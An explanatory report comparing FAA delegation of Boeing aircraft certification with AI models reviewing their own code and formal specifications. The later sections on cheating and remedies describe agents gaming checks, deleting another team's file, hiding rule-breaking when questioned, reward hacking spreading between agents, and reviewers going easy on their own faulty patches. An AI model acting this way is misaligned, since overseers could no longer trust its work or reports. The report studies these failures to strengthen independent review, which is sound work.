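Three-quarters of the staff did not answer, so these percentages are a poor guide to opinion across the agency. The respondents who doubted that the FAA would address safety concerns were about 12% of everyone MITRE asked. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and MITRE ran the survey while the agency faced intense criticism over the MAX. Still, hundreds of safety employees seriously doubted their own managers. Government reviewers, too, can feel pressure from the company they review if it has influence with their superiors.

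### How Congress changed the rules

The 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure adequate independence. It also criticized the FAA's oversight. The FAA had not yet adopted a way to direct its oversight to the greatest risks, and engineers in its Boeing office struggled to combine oversight with their own certification work. The auditors doubted that the FAA's arrangements would detect future serious problems.

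The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, and two remain open, neither of which concerns the independence of ODA staff. One would update the rule for changes to existing aircraft so that it deals better with new technology and exceptions. The other would make procedures and records clearer in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose work includes pilot training.

Congress had already passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Elias noted that it repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The Act left the ODA system in place but changed four parts of it.

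The FAA approves each new reviewer and can refuse people who lack the necessary skills, but Boeing still pays the reviewers. In 2021 the FAA complained that Boeing was replacing experienced engineers who had left during the pandemic with younger staff who lacked the required expertise.

A manufacturer seeking a type certificate for an airliner must give the FAA safety-critical information, even where the agency has delegated the finding. This includes the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that, like MCAS, can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The manufacturer can disclose only what it knows, but it must do so regardless of how dangerous it considers the system. This matters because Boeing had underestimated the danger of MCAS.

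The FAA must assign suitably qualified employees to advise the reviewers, but only at manufacturers of large airliners and their engine suppliers. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's ODA, told Aviation Week that every member of the unit now had at least one named person to contact at the agency. According to Dostert, representatives had needed permission to contact the FAA during the MAX programme.

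The Act's ban on interfering with reviewers covers undue pressure and some ordinary management decisions, such as giving reviewers work unrelated to their certification duties, so it addresses the conflict of roles that Boeing's staff described in 2016. It is much harder for the law to protect a reviewer who hesitates because a delivery date is approaching, even though nobody has mentioned it.

These measures deal mainly with pressure and missing information. They would have made it harder for Boeing to keep the ten-second simulator test from the FAA, but they offer less protection when the company and the agency share an assumption. For an AI reviewer, the nearest equivalents would be giving outsiders the right to see its original reports and barring the developer from changing its instructions to get a favourable result.

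### Whether the protections worked

The Act also required an expert panel to review Boeing's ODA and safety culture. The panel's February 2024 report made 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agreed with all of them and is tracking their completion.

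The panel also commented on Boeing's safety management system, a formal process for identifying hazards and reducing risk before an accident happens. Boeing had promised the FAA that it would use the system to learn from breaches of the rules. Employees told the panel they thought the system should run alongside existing safety processes without disturbing them. Auditors later found a similar separation in the factories, where the system for recording manufacturing faults was not connected to the safety management system.

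The Department of Transportation's Inspector General published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* in October 2024. The Inspector General's auditors examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

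Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation before it updated its procedures in June 2023, and no more than seven days afterwards. But it often left out details the agency needed to judge whether the company had investigated properly. A reviewer who complained could therefore wait more than a year for an answer while still working for the people she had complained about.

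The FAA has also accused Boeing of pressing a quality inspector to approve a jet that did not meet standards so that the company could meet a delivery deadline. The accusation was part of a set of proposed penalties totalling $3.1 million, as *Federal Aviation Administration fines Boeing $3.1 million over safety violations* reported.

The auditors were equally critical of how the FAA examined factories. It carried out more than 300 audits in three years, far more than the 54 its rules required, but production problems persisted. Inspectors relied on their own experience to choose much of what they examined, and they rarely visited outside the first shift, Monday to Friday. At the 737 factory they recorded 107 faults in inspection and testing and classified only three as systemic. One of the faults they classified as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

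The number of audits was therefore a poor guide to what the FAA would find. First article inspections were more informative. In these inspections, which are supposed to happen at the start of production, the manufacturer measures an early part against the full design to confirm that the production process works. Only one of seven sections of the 787's fuselage had a completed first article inspection, and it was also the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspection prevented errors, but the auditors had found a serious gap that neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed.

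Some of the audit's evidence supports relying on the company. Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance recorded from 2021 to 2023, and the FAA initiated the rest. Companies can avoid penalties by disclosing faults voluntarily, so the figure partly reflects that incentive. It still suggests that outside inspectors working alone would have missed many problems that company staff could see.

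### The first attempt to return Boeing's authority

By August 2023, some FAA managers wanted Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787. The auditors asked what criteria Boeing would have to meet. FAA officials said that criteria existed, but they could not produce any.

The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The auditors analysed the official's data and found that the average number of problems per final 737 inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month since December 2020, or nearly three in total. The rise did not support the claim of improvement, but it does not prove that the aircraft were getting worse, because stricter inspectors might explain part of it. The FAA had made only three final inspections of 787s before the request.

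The managers behind the request did not know about the open allegations of undue pressure, which a different FAA group was handling. Yet FAA managers thought reviewers were most likely to come under pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate.

A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request. Investigators published a photograph taken at Boeing's factory that showed the plug closed with no bolts in three visible places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the government's own final inspection had passed an aircraft with missing bolts. The inspectors were independent of Boeing, but they came too late in the process, or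 looked in the wrong place, to see the fault.

The Inspector General recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for returning authority and involve the group that oversees the ODA in writing them. The FAA agreed.

### The weekly alternation

The weekly turns that began on 29 September 2025 were more gradual and at first covered only some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said taking turns would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether mechanics were following the approved design. The door plug gives some support to that argument, since an inspector on the factory floor could have seen that the bolts were missing.

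In July 2026, the FAA returned full authority to certify 737 MAX and 787 planes to Boeing, based on eight months of "comparable" findings about production quality (FAA, 2026). Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, called the decision a significant milestone for Boeing as it increased production. Funk reported that the FAA had gradually raised its monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft to 47 over the previous year.

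Alternating inspections by week gave the FAA better evidence than it had in 2023. FAA and Boeing inspectors saw similar aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a large difference in their findings would probably have come from the inspectors. The arrangement also tested Boeing's employees while they did final inspections, which FAA managers had told the auditors was necessary before they could judge Boeing's measures against undue pressure.

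In its announcement, the FAA left out figures needed to judge how strong the evidence is. It did not state how many aircraft each side inspected, how many faults each found, how serious they were, or how large a difference would have counted against Boeing. It also did not mention setting criteria in advance, as the Inspector General had recommended, or say whether any inspector had complained of pressure during the trial. Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and the company had a strong reason not to pressure them until the trial ended.

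Rare faults are especially hard to compare. The production limits imply that each side could have certified at most about 190 Boeing 737s in eight months. If FAA inspectors missed a serious fault on 1 aircraft in 100 and Boeing's missed one on 2 in 100, the FAA would miss about two such faults and Boeing about four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The missed faults would also not appear in either side's findings.

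Having Boeing and the FAA inspect the same aircraft would reveal more. Suppose Boeing's inspector finds 12 faults and the FAA's inspector finds 10, including 6 of Boeing's 12. If the two work independently, the FAA's inspector has probably found about half of all the faults, just as he found half of Boeing's, so there are about 20 in total. Together the inspectors have found 16, which leaves about 4 that both missed.

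This estimate is too low if the inspectors think alike. Suppose they learned from the same checklist, and 9 of the FAA's 10 faults are also on Boeing's list. The same calculation gives a total of about 13, which is the number they have found between them, so the inspection looks complete. But the aircraft may have 20 faults, 7 of which are not on the checklist. The more alike two reviewers are, the more the estimate overstates the share of faults they have found, and this also applies to two sessions of one AI model.

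### Why agreement on aircraft says little about designs

An airworthiness inspector can answer most questions by checking the aircraft against the approved design, such as whether a bolt is in the specified place. Two competent inspectors should usually agree, and the FAA can compare inspectors across hundreds of nearly identical aircraft.

A reviewer of a new design has no such answer to consult. To judge whether pilots will respond to a fault within four seconds, or whether one burning battery cell will ignite its neighbours, the reviewer has to decide what evidence would settle the question and whether the company has produced it. Each design raises its own questions, so there is no long series of similar decisions to compare, and a mistake may not show up until the aircraft has been in service for years.

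The original 737 MAX shows the difference. If Boeing and the FAA had taken weekly turns inspecting new MAX aircraft in 2018, both could have confirmed that MCAS was installed as designed and used one sensor at a time. Their findings could have matched on every aircraft, including the two that crashed.

The FAA seems to treat the two jobs differently too. On 3 August 2026, two weeks after Boeing resumed issuing all its airworthiness certificates, the agency approved the design of the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilots' behaviour and cockpit alerts. It had also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system. It did not say how much of the remaining work it had delegated. In 2022 Aviation Week reported that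 more than 90% of the work on airliner projects was routinely delegated, so Boeing's reviewers can do most of the certification even when the FAA is closely involved in the critical parts.

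## Experiments on AI models that check their own work

Researchers can plant errors in a program, or use problems with known answers, and count the errors an AI reviewer misses. They can also change who wrote the program and keep everything else the same. Boeing's representatives can't be measured this way, because nobody can count the dangerous assumptions they examined.

Who wrote the code could affect how many faults a reviewer misses. In a hypothetical example, a developer's AI writes 100 programs, 10 of them faulty. A reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the author's overlooks 10% of the faulty programs, so one gets through. A reviewer that misreads the requirements the same way the author did overlooks 60%, so six get through.

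Adding a second reviewer also helps much less when both reviewers are sessions of the author's model. Two independent reviewers, each missing 10%, would together let through an average of 0.1 of the ten faulty programs. Suppose instead that the misreading explains between five and six of the ten, that no session of the author's model catches those, and that each session misses a tenth of the rest. A second session would then reduce the number of faulty programs that get through from 6 to about 5.6.

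### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. The comparison included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. On the 71-model leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing among them would match a third of the time. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing.

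Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since good test questions include wrong answers that look right. But related models agreed more than others. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models made fewer errors, but the errors they did make were more similar, even when the models came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

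Kim and colleagues then used each company's best model as a judge that marked other models' answers against its own. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated models better than themselves because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answer was different. This is a problem for a developer who uses an older, trusted model to check a newer one.

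The leaderboard's 60% covers only questions that the reviewer would also have got wrong, so it is not a miss rate like the one in the example. Experiments with whole programs address the question more directly. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the same kind of screening test as in 1986. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

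The most common cause was a geometric mistake. Part of the program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 6, because a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) covers all three. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which here has a radius of 13, so they would answer that the points do not fit. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three of the experiment's programming languages, and a reviewer who thought of the same shortcut would approve the faulty code.

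When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs failed on the same ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 contest problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

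Neither study compared the AI with people writing the same programs, so the studies do not show that two models are less independent than two engineers who trained together. Human authors and reviewers also share mistakes, as the 1986 result suggests.

### Going easy on their own work

A reviewer can also be too lenient toward work it produced. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. The preference may be justified if the text is better. A more telling experiment keeps the work the same and changes only how the reviewer receives it.

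In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate their own work. In one task, a model wrote a patch, a change meant to fix a bug in a real software project, and rated how likely it was to be correct. It gave the rating either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a new one where the user supplied the patch. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

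When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99 times in 100. This fell to 92 when it rated the patch in a follow-up message, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In both cases, the ratings rose mainly for faulty patches. In another setting, comments planted in the code had led the model to write insecure code, and it was five times as likely to approve that code in the original conversation as in a new one.

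Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The leniency therefore seems to come from continuing the conversation rather than from being told who wrote the patch.

A developer could easily miss this effect, because trials of AI reviewers often use a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, it told good patches from bad ones about 99 times in 100. A developer who relied on that result would overestimate how well a model checks its own patches in the same conversation.

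In new conversations, GPT-5 could recognize most of its own faulty patches, which is encouraging for self-review. It was far from the pessimistic reviewer in the example. But a patch counted as faulty only if it failed the project's tests. If GPT-5 misread a bug report in a way the tests did not cover and then rated its patch favourably, both the patch and the rating would have counted as correct.

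### Whether a different model does better

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 contest problems and review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether that program was correct.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts | Repaired | Still faulty | Working drafts broken |
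|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 12 (36%) | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 7 (21%) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 7 (70%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 (70%) | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired most of its own faulty drafts, so a review can be useful even when a model checks its own work. Claude's review of its own drafts produced no overall improvement. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's ten faulty drafts than Claude did, and it broke 13 of Claude's working drafts.

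The 70% is only a rough guide to what a reviewer would miss, because there were only ten drafts and a reviewer might notice a fault without knowing how to repair it. Claude took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5, so Xiang and colleagues suspect that it had already checked its work while writing, leaving few easy faults to find. They also point out that the instructions encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer had to produce a program even if the draft was fine.

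Skill may also explain the result of the most successful pairing. GPT-5.5 solved 89.7% of the problems with Claude as its reviewer, but Claude solved 91.4% when it wrote the programs alone.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including code modules and tutorials, in which 150 errors had been planted. A new session of Claude and a session of GPT-5.4 did about equally well but found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

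Song's data on Claude are less reliable than the rest. Song excluded one run after an audit found that its results might not be unedited model output. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported that Claude reviewed better in a new session than in the original one. Without the doubtful run, that advantage was small and not statistically significant. Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence for starting a new conversation, because they tested ten models and, in the patch task, could compare ratings with test results.

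### When AI writes the specification too

In these experiments, people specified what the program should do. A developer that wants proofs may also have its AI write the formal specification, and a proof checker does not check whether that specification is correct.

The usual danger is a specification that is too weak. *VerusEval* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection, so a program could satisfy it by returning a list of zeros of that length. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives another example, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a program that always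 returns an empty list satisfies it.

In the extreme case, the specification is vacuous. It may apply only under conditions that no input can meet, or require something that is always true. Every program then satisfies it, and the proof checker will accept a proof for any program.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote when given both the requirements and a program, and identified another type of failure, the "misled" specification. If the program is faulty, the model may describe what the program does instead of what it is required to do. A proof would then confirm that the faulty program meets its specification. Developers could reduce this risk by having the AI write the specification before any code exists, though the AI might still misread the requirements.

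According to *Spec-Harness* (2026), most researchers have judged these specifications by whether a verification tool accepts the program together with its specification, but a vacuous specification can pass this test. A stricter test is to prove that a generated specification means the same as a trusted one. If the attempt fails, the specification may be wrong or the proof may be too hard for the tool, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains.

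*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) avoids this problem by testing specifications on concrete examples. A specification is too strict if it rejects a correct answer and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. The wrong answers came from Codeforces, a contest site where participants try to break each other's programs. On correct answers alone, 77% of the specifications by GPT-5.3-Codex passed. Adding wrong answers reduced this to 58%. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82% to 78%, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from 59% to 51%.

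The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong. This miss rate of about 26% is between those of the two reviewers in the example.

### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each one, the AI turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, published in 2025, the best systems completed every step for one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three newer systems, and Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model completed 59 problems. The original systems had ten minutes and poorer tools, so better models explain only part of the improvement.

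Even 59 is too low a measure of what Claude Code could do. Over several rounds of instructions, it wrote an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems, but could prove the specification equivalent to the reference for only 41.6%. Most of the gap came from the benchmark, where Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. Many were slips in translating English into logic, such as writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, a function might have to return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. With "and", the specification would require that the list is never empty, which no program can ensure. For 13 other problems, the English description allowed more than one sensible reading, and Claude had chosen a different one from the reference.

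The evidence for the errors in the references is strong. CLEVER's developers had reason to defend their work, but reviewed every finding and accepted them all. Two systems built on other companies' models also found the benchmark at fault in nearly all the same cases.

The 98.8% figure has weaker support because it rests on Claude's judgement of its own specifications. Claude made each judgement in a new session and the researchers inspected the results, but the CLEVER team did not review this part. In the first round, which used the simplest instructions, Claude found faults in 10 of its own specifications, and 91.3% counted as valid. If Claude overlooked faults at the same rate as GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have missed three or four more, which would lower the 91.3% to about 89%. The estimate is rough because it borrows a rate from another model and another task. It suggests that Claude's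 specifications for short, self-contained functions were mostly good, and better than the human-written references.

The audit also shows that requiring a formal proof can reveal faults that people missed. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against the reference specifications, it traced 44 of its failures to errors in the references. But it successfully proved programs correct against 34 other flawed references, more often when the error made the reference weaker, so the proof attempts alone exposed only about half of the errors.

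Comparing two specifications exposed most of the others. Claude had written its own version from the English description without seeing the reference, so trying to prove the two equivalent revealed the differences. This works best when the two specifications have different authors, since two sessions of one model could misread the description in the same way. The comparison can also fail because CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either, and Claude proved two equivalences of that kind.

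### How often agents cheat

AI agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

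The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, although it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These rates measure how often agents cheat while carrying out tasks, not the share of faulty programs that a model would approve. A model that almost never cheats can still misread a requirement when writing a program and miss that mistake when reviewing it. Cheating rates do indicate how often agents that write code will try to get around a check. If an agent only has to make some tests pass, it may do so without solving the problem. An agent could also take shortcuts when reviewing, for example by reporting that it ran a test when it did not.

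Asking an AI model whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises with set rules, and every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not reliably admit this when asked, and described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI detected the attempts with a separate AI monitor that read the full record of each run. It had tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified. An AI reviewer can therefore be useful when it has the whole record and somebody has tested it on known cases.

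Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated, some by copying the rejected idea. Vaid studied agents that wrote solutions, so the effect on reviewers is unknown. Keeping reviewers away from the shared record where solution-writing agents exchange methods would still be sensible.

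### Which remedies restore independence

Khullar and colleagues found that letting models reason more before rating their own patches did not consistently make them less lenient. Song cites an earlier experiment in the same series in which a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms and found no more errors.

A new conversation removes one source of dependence, the reviewer's leniency toward work it has just produced, but misunderstandings that come from the model's training remain. Song also tried hiding the original requirements from reviewers, to make them judge the work on its own merits. This slightly raised the scores of the two weaker models but not of the strongest. Hiding the requirements would be a bad way to look for a misread requirement, because the reviewer needs to see the requirement to recognize the misreading.

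Having a different model check the work restores some independence, if that model is good enough. The developer should choose it by testing how many of the author's actual mistakes it catches, because using a model from another company guarantees little independence. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that chose the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong.

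A formal proof provides an independent check only on whether the program meets its specification. The most useful checks on the specification itself came from outside the model that wrote it, and included wrong answers that contestants had already exposed and a second specification by a different author. Human work also needs outside checks. *Intent Formalization* reports that automated tests on a set of specifications that experts had labelled by hand found three with the wrong label and two with copying errors that made them inconsistent.

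## AI verification run by developers, as practised in 2025 and 2026

Proving a program correct used to take specialists years, which ruled it out for most software. AI has made it much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal verification startup. Claude has also written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At Google DeepMind, a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code proved several security properties of code behind the messaging app Signal.

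In all three projects, AI wrote the proofs, but people outside the company had written either the code or the statement the AI had to prove.

| Project | Who wrote the code | Where the specification came from | Check on the specification | What outsiders can re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on 123 libraries | Open-source developers, with some patches by Claude | Existing tests, converted automatically | The tests existed before the project | Proofs for programs that needed no changes |
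| Claude on Fermat's Last Theorem | No code involved | Mathematicians | Automatic comparison with a public version of the statement | The whole proof |
| AlphaProof Code on Signal | Signal's developers | An AI agent guided by people | Human guidance during the writing | The published proofs |

### From fuzz tests to proofs

Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for faults in open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that repeatedly feeds random data to a library and checks whether it crashes. If the library reads image files, most of the data will be broken images, which is useful because attackers send broken images too. But a fuzz test can't try every input. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer that tried a million a second would take about 38 billion years to try them all.

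Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs across the 123 libraries. Each statement has roughly this form:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

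A memory-safety error occurs when a program tries to use memory it should not use, as when CrowdStrike's software tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. An assertion is a condition that a programmer wrote into the code because it should always hold. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, put the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gave a figure of a billion lines for the project. At either length, nobody will read all the proofs. Nobody has to, because Rocq checks every step, but people do need to read the statements being proved.

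Those statements came from existing tests, which is one of the project's strengths because it meant Claude did not decide what the programs should do. Anthropic had not written the libraries either, so it had no reason to hide their faults. It did have an interest in showing how much Claude could do, which might tempt a company to exaggerate what its proofs cover.

The conversion from test to statement most needs outside review, because a mistake there could leave the statement weaker than the test. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET mentions a reviewer from outside the two companies. Anthropic did invite independent verification, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the components that a reader has to trust. The unproved specifications let outsiders see where the method failed.

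Claude also found and patched bugs during this work. OpenNET reported hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that made it write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs. A proof about a patched program doesn't apply to the original, so users of the original don't benefit until the library's maintainers adopt the patch.

### What the no-crash property leaves out

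Each proof covers one test program, which calls particular library functions in a particular way. Another program could call the same functions in a different order and crash. The test programs also run as a single thread, or sequence of instructions. Many real applications run several threads at once, and two threads that change the same data can cause faults that never occur in a single-threaded program.

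The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or personal computers use, running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Compiling the same library for another processor produces different instructions, which the proofs do not cover. The proofs are still good evidence about that version, because most faults in the source code would probably show up on both processors. OpenNET noted that the proofs also leave out faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads parts of its code only when it runs.

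A program can also satisfy the property and do the wrong thing. Hospital pump software that always delivered ten times the correct dose might never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should behave. In software testing, an oracle is a way of telling whether a result is wrong. A crash is an oracle that works for any program, but the tester has to know the right dose to recognize a wrong one. Anthropic tried four ways of using AI models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

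The no-crash property is still important because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a program. But since it suits every library, it specifies little about what each one should do.

### Proofs of more than safety from crashes

Anthropic also had Claude attempt some stronger specifications. OpenNET reported a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. Because the requirements came from this document, a reader can compare the formal statement against it.

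Another experiment came closer to developer-run AI verification. Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of Python, along with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. But the description and the interpreter could both contain the same misunderstanding of Python.

Anthropic could look for such misunderstandings by comparing the new interpreter with CPython, the standard one. It generated more than 1.7 million random Python programs and ran them on both. The results matched 99.95% of the time, leaving roughly 850 programs on which they differed. According to OpenNET, the differences were known edge cases.

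Because the proof ties the new interpreter to its formal description, any disagreement with CPython points to a gap in the description. CPython's behaviour therefore served as a check from outside the model, and a better one than asking another session of Claude to reread the description. The comparison covered only the kinds of program that the random generator produced. It also required a trusted older program, which a developer writing something new may not have.

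### Fermat's Last Theorem and Signal

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. An outsider needs to understand little more than this statement to know what Claude proved.

Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, a language and proof checker. A landmark formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave the agents only occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. When Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the tool could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project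 manager".

In early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. About 7% of the finished proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts. Such leftovers do no harm in a proof, because Lean must verify every step the result depends on, though they would worry a reviewer of ordinary software.

Anthropic published the whole proof. A separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had begun a multi-year effort to formalize the theorem in 2024, said that the proof relied only on the axioms of mathematics. Human review of the original proof was much slower. Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993, and two months passed before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that Lean would not have accepted. Wiles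 took another year to close it.

Few programs have a specification this good. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what the theorem states, and that statement needs no validation against the physical world.

Signal is a more typical case. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reported about 6.5 million lines of proof that depend on about 26,000 lines a reader has to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. One of the specified properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. A specialist who read 200 of the trusted lines an hour would need 130 hours, so an outside review is feasible but takes far more work than reading Fermat's theorem.

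DeepMind also separated its agents' jobs. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and others wrote the proofs. Lean checked each proof against the approved specification, so a stuck agent could not make its task easier by changing what it had to prove. This is a sensible form of managerial independence inside one system, but it would not correct a misunderstanding in the specification.

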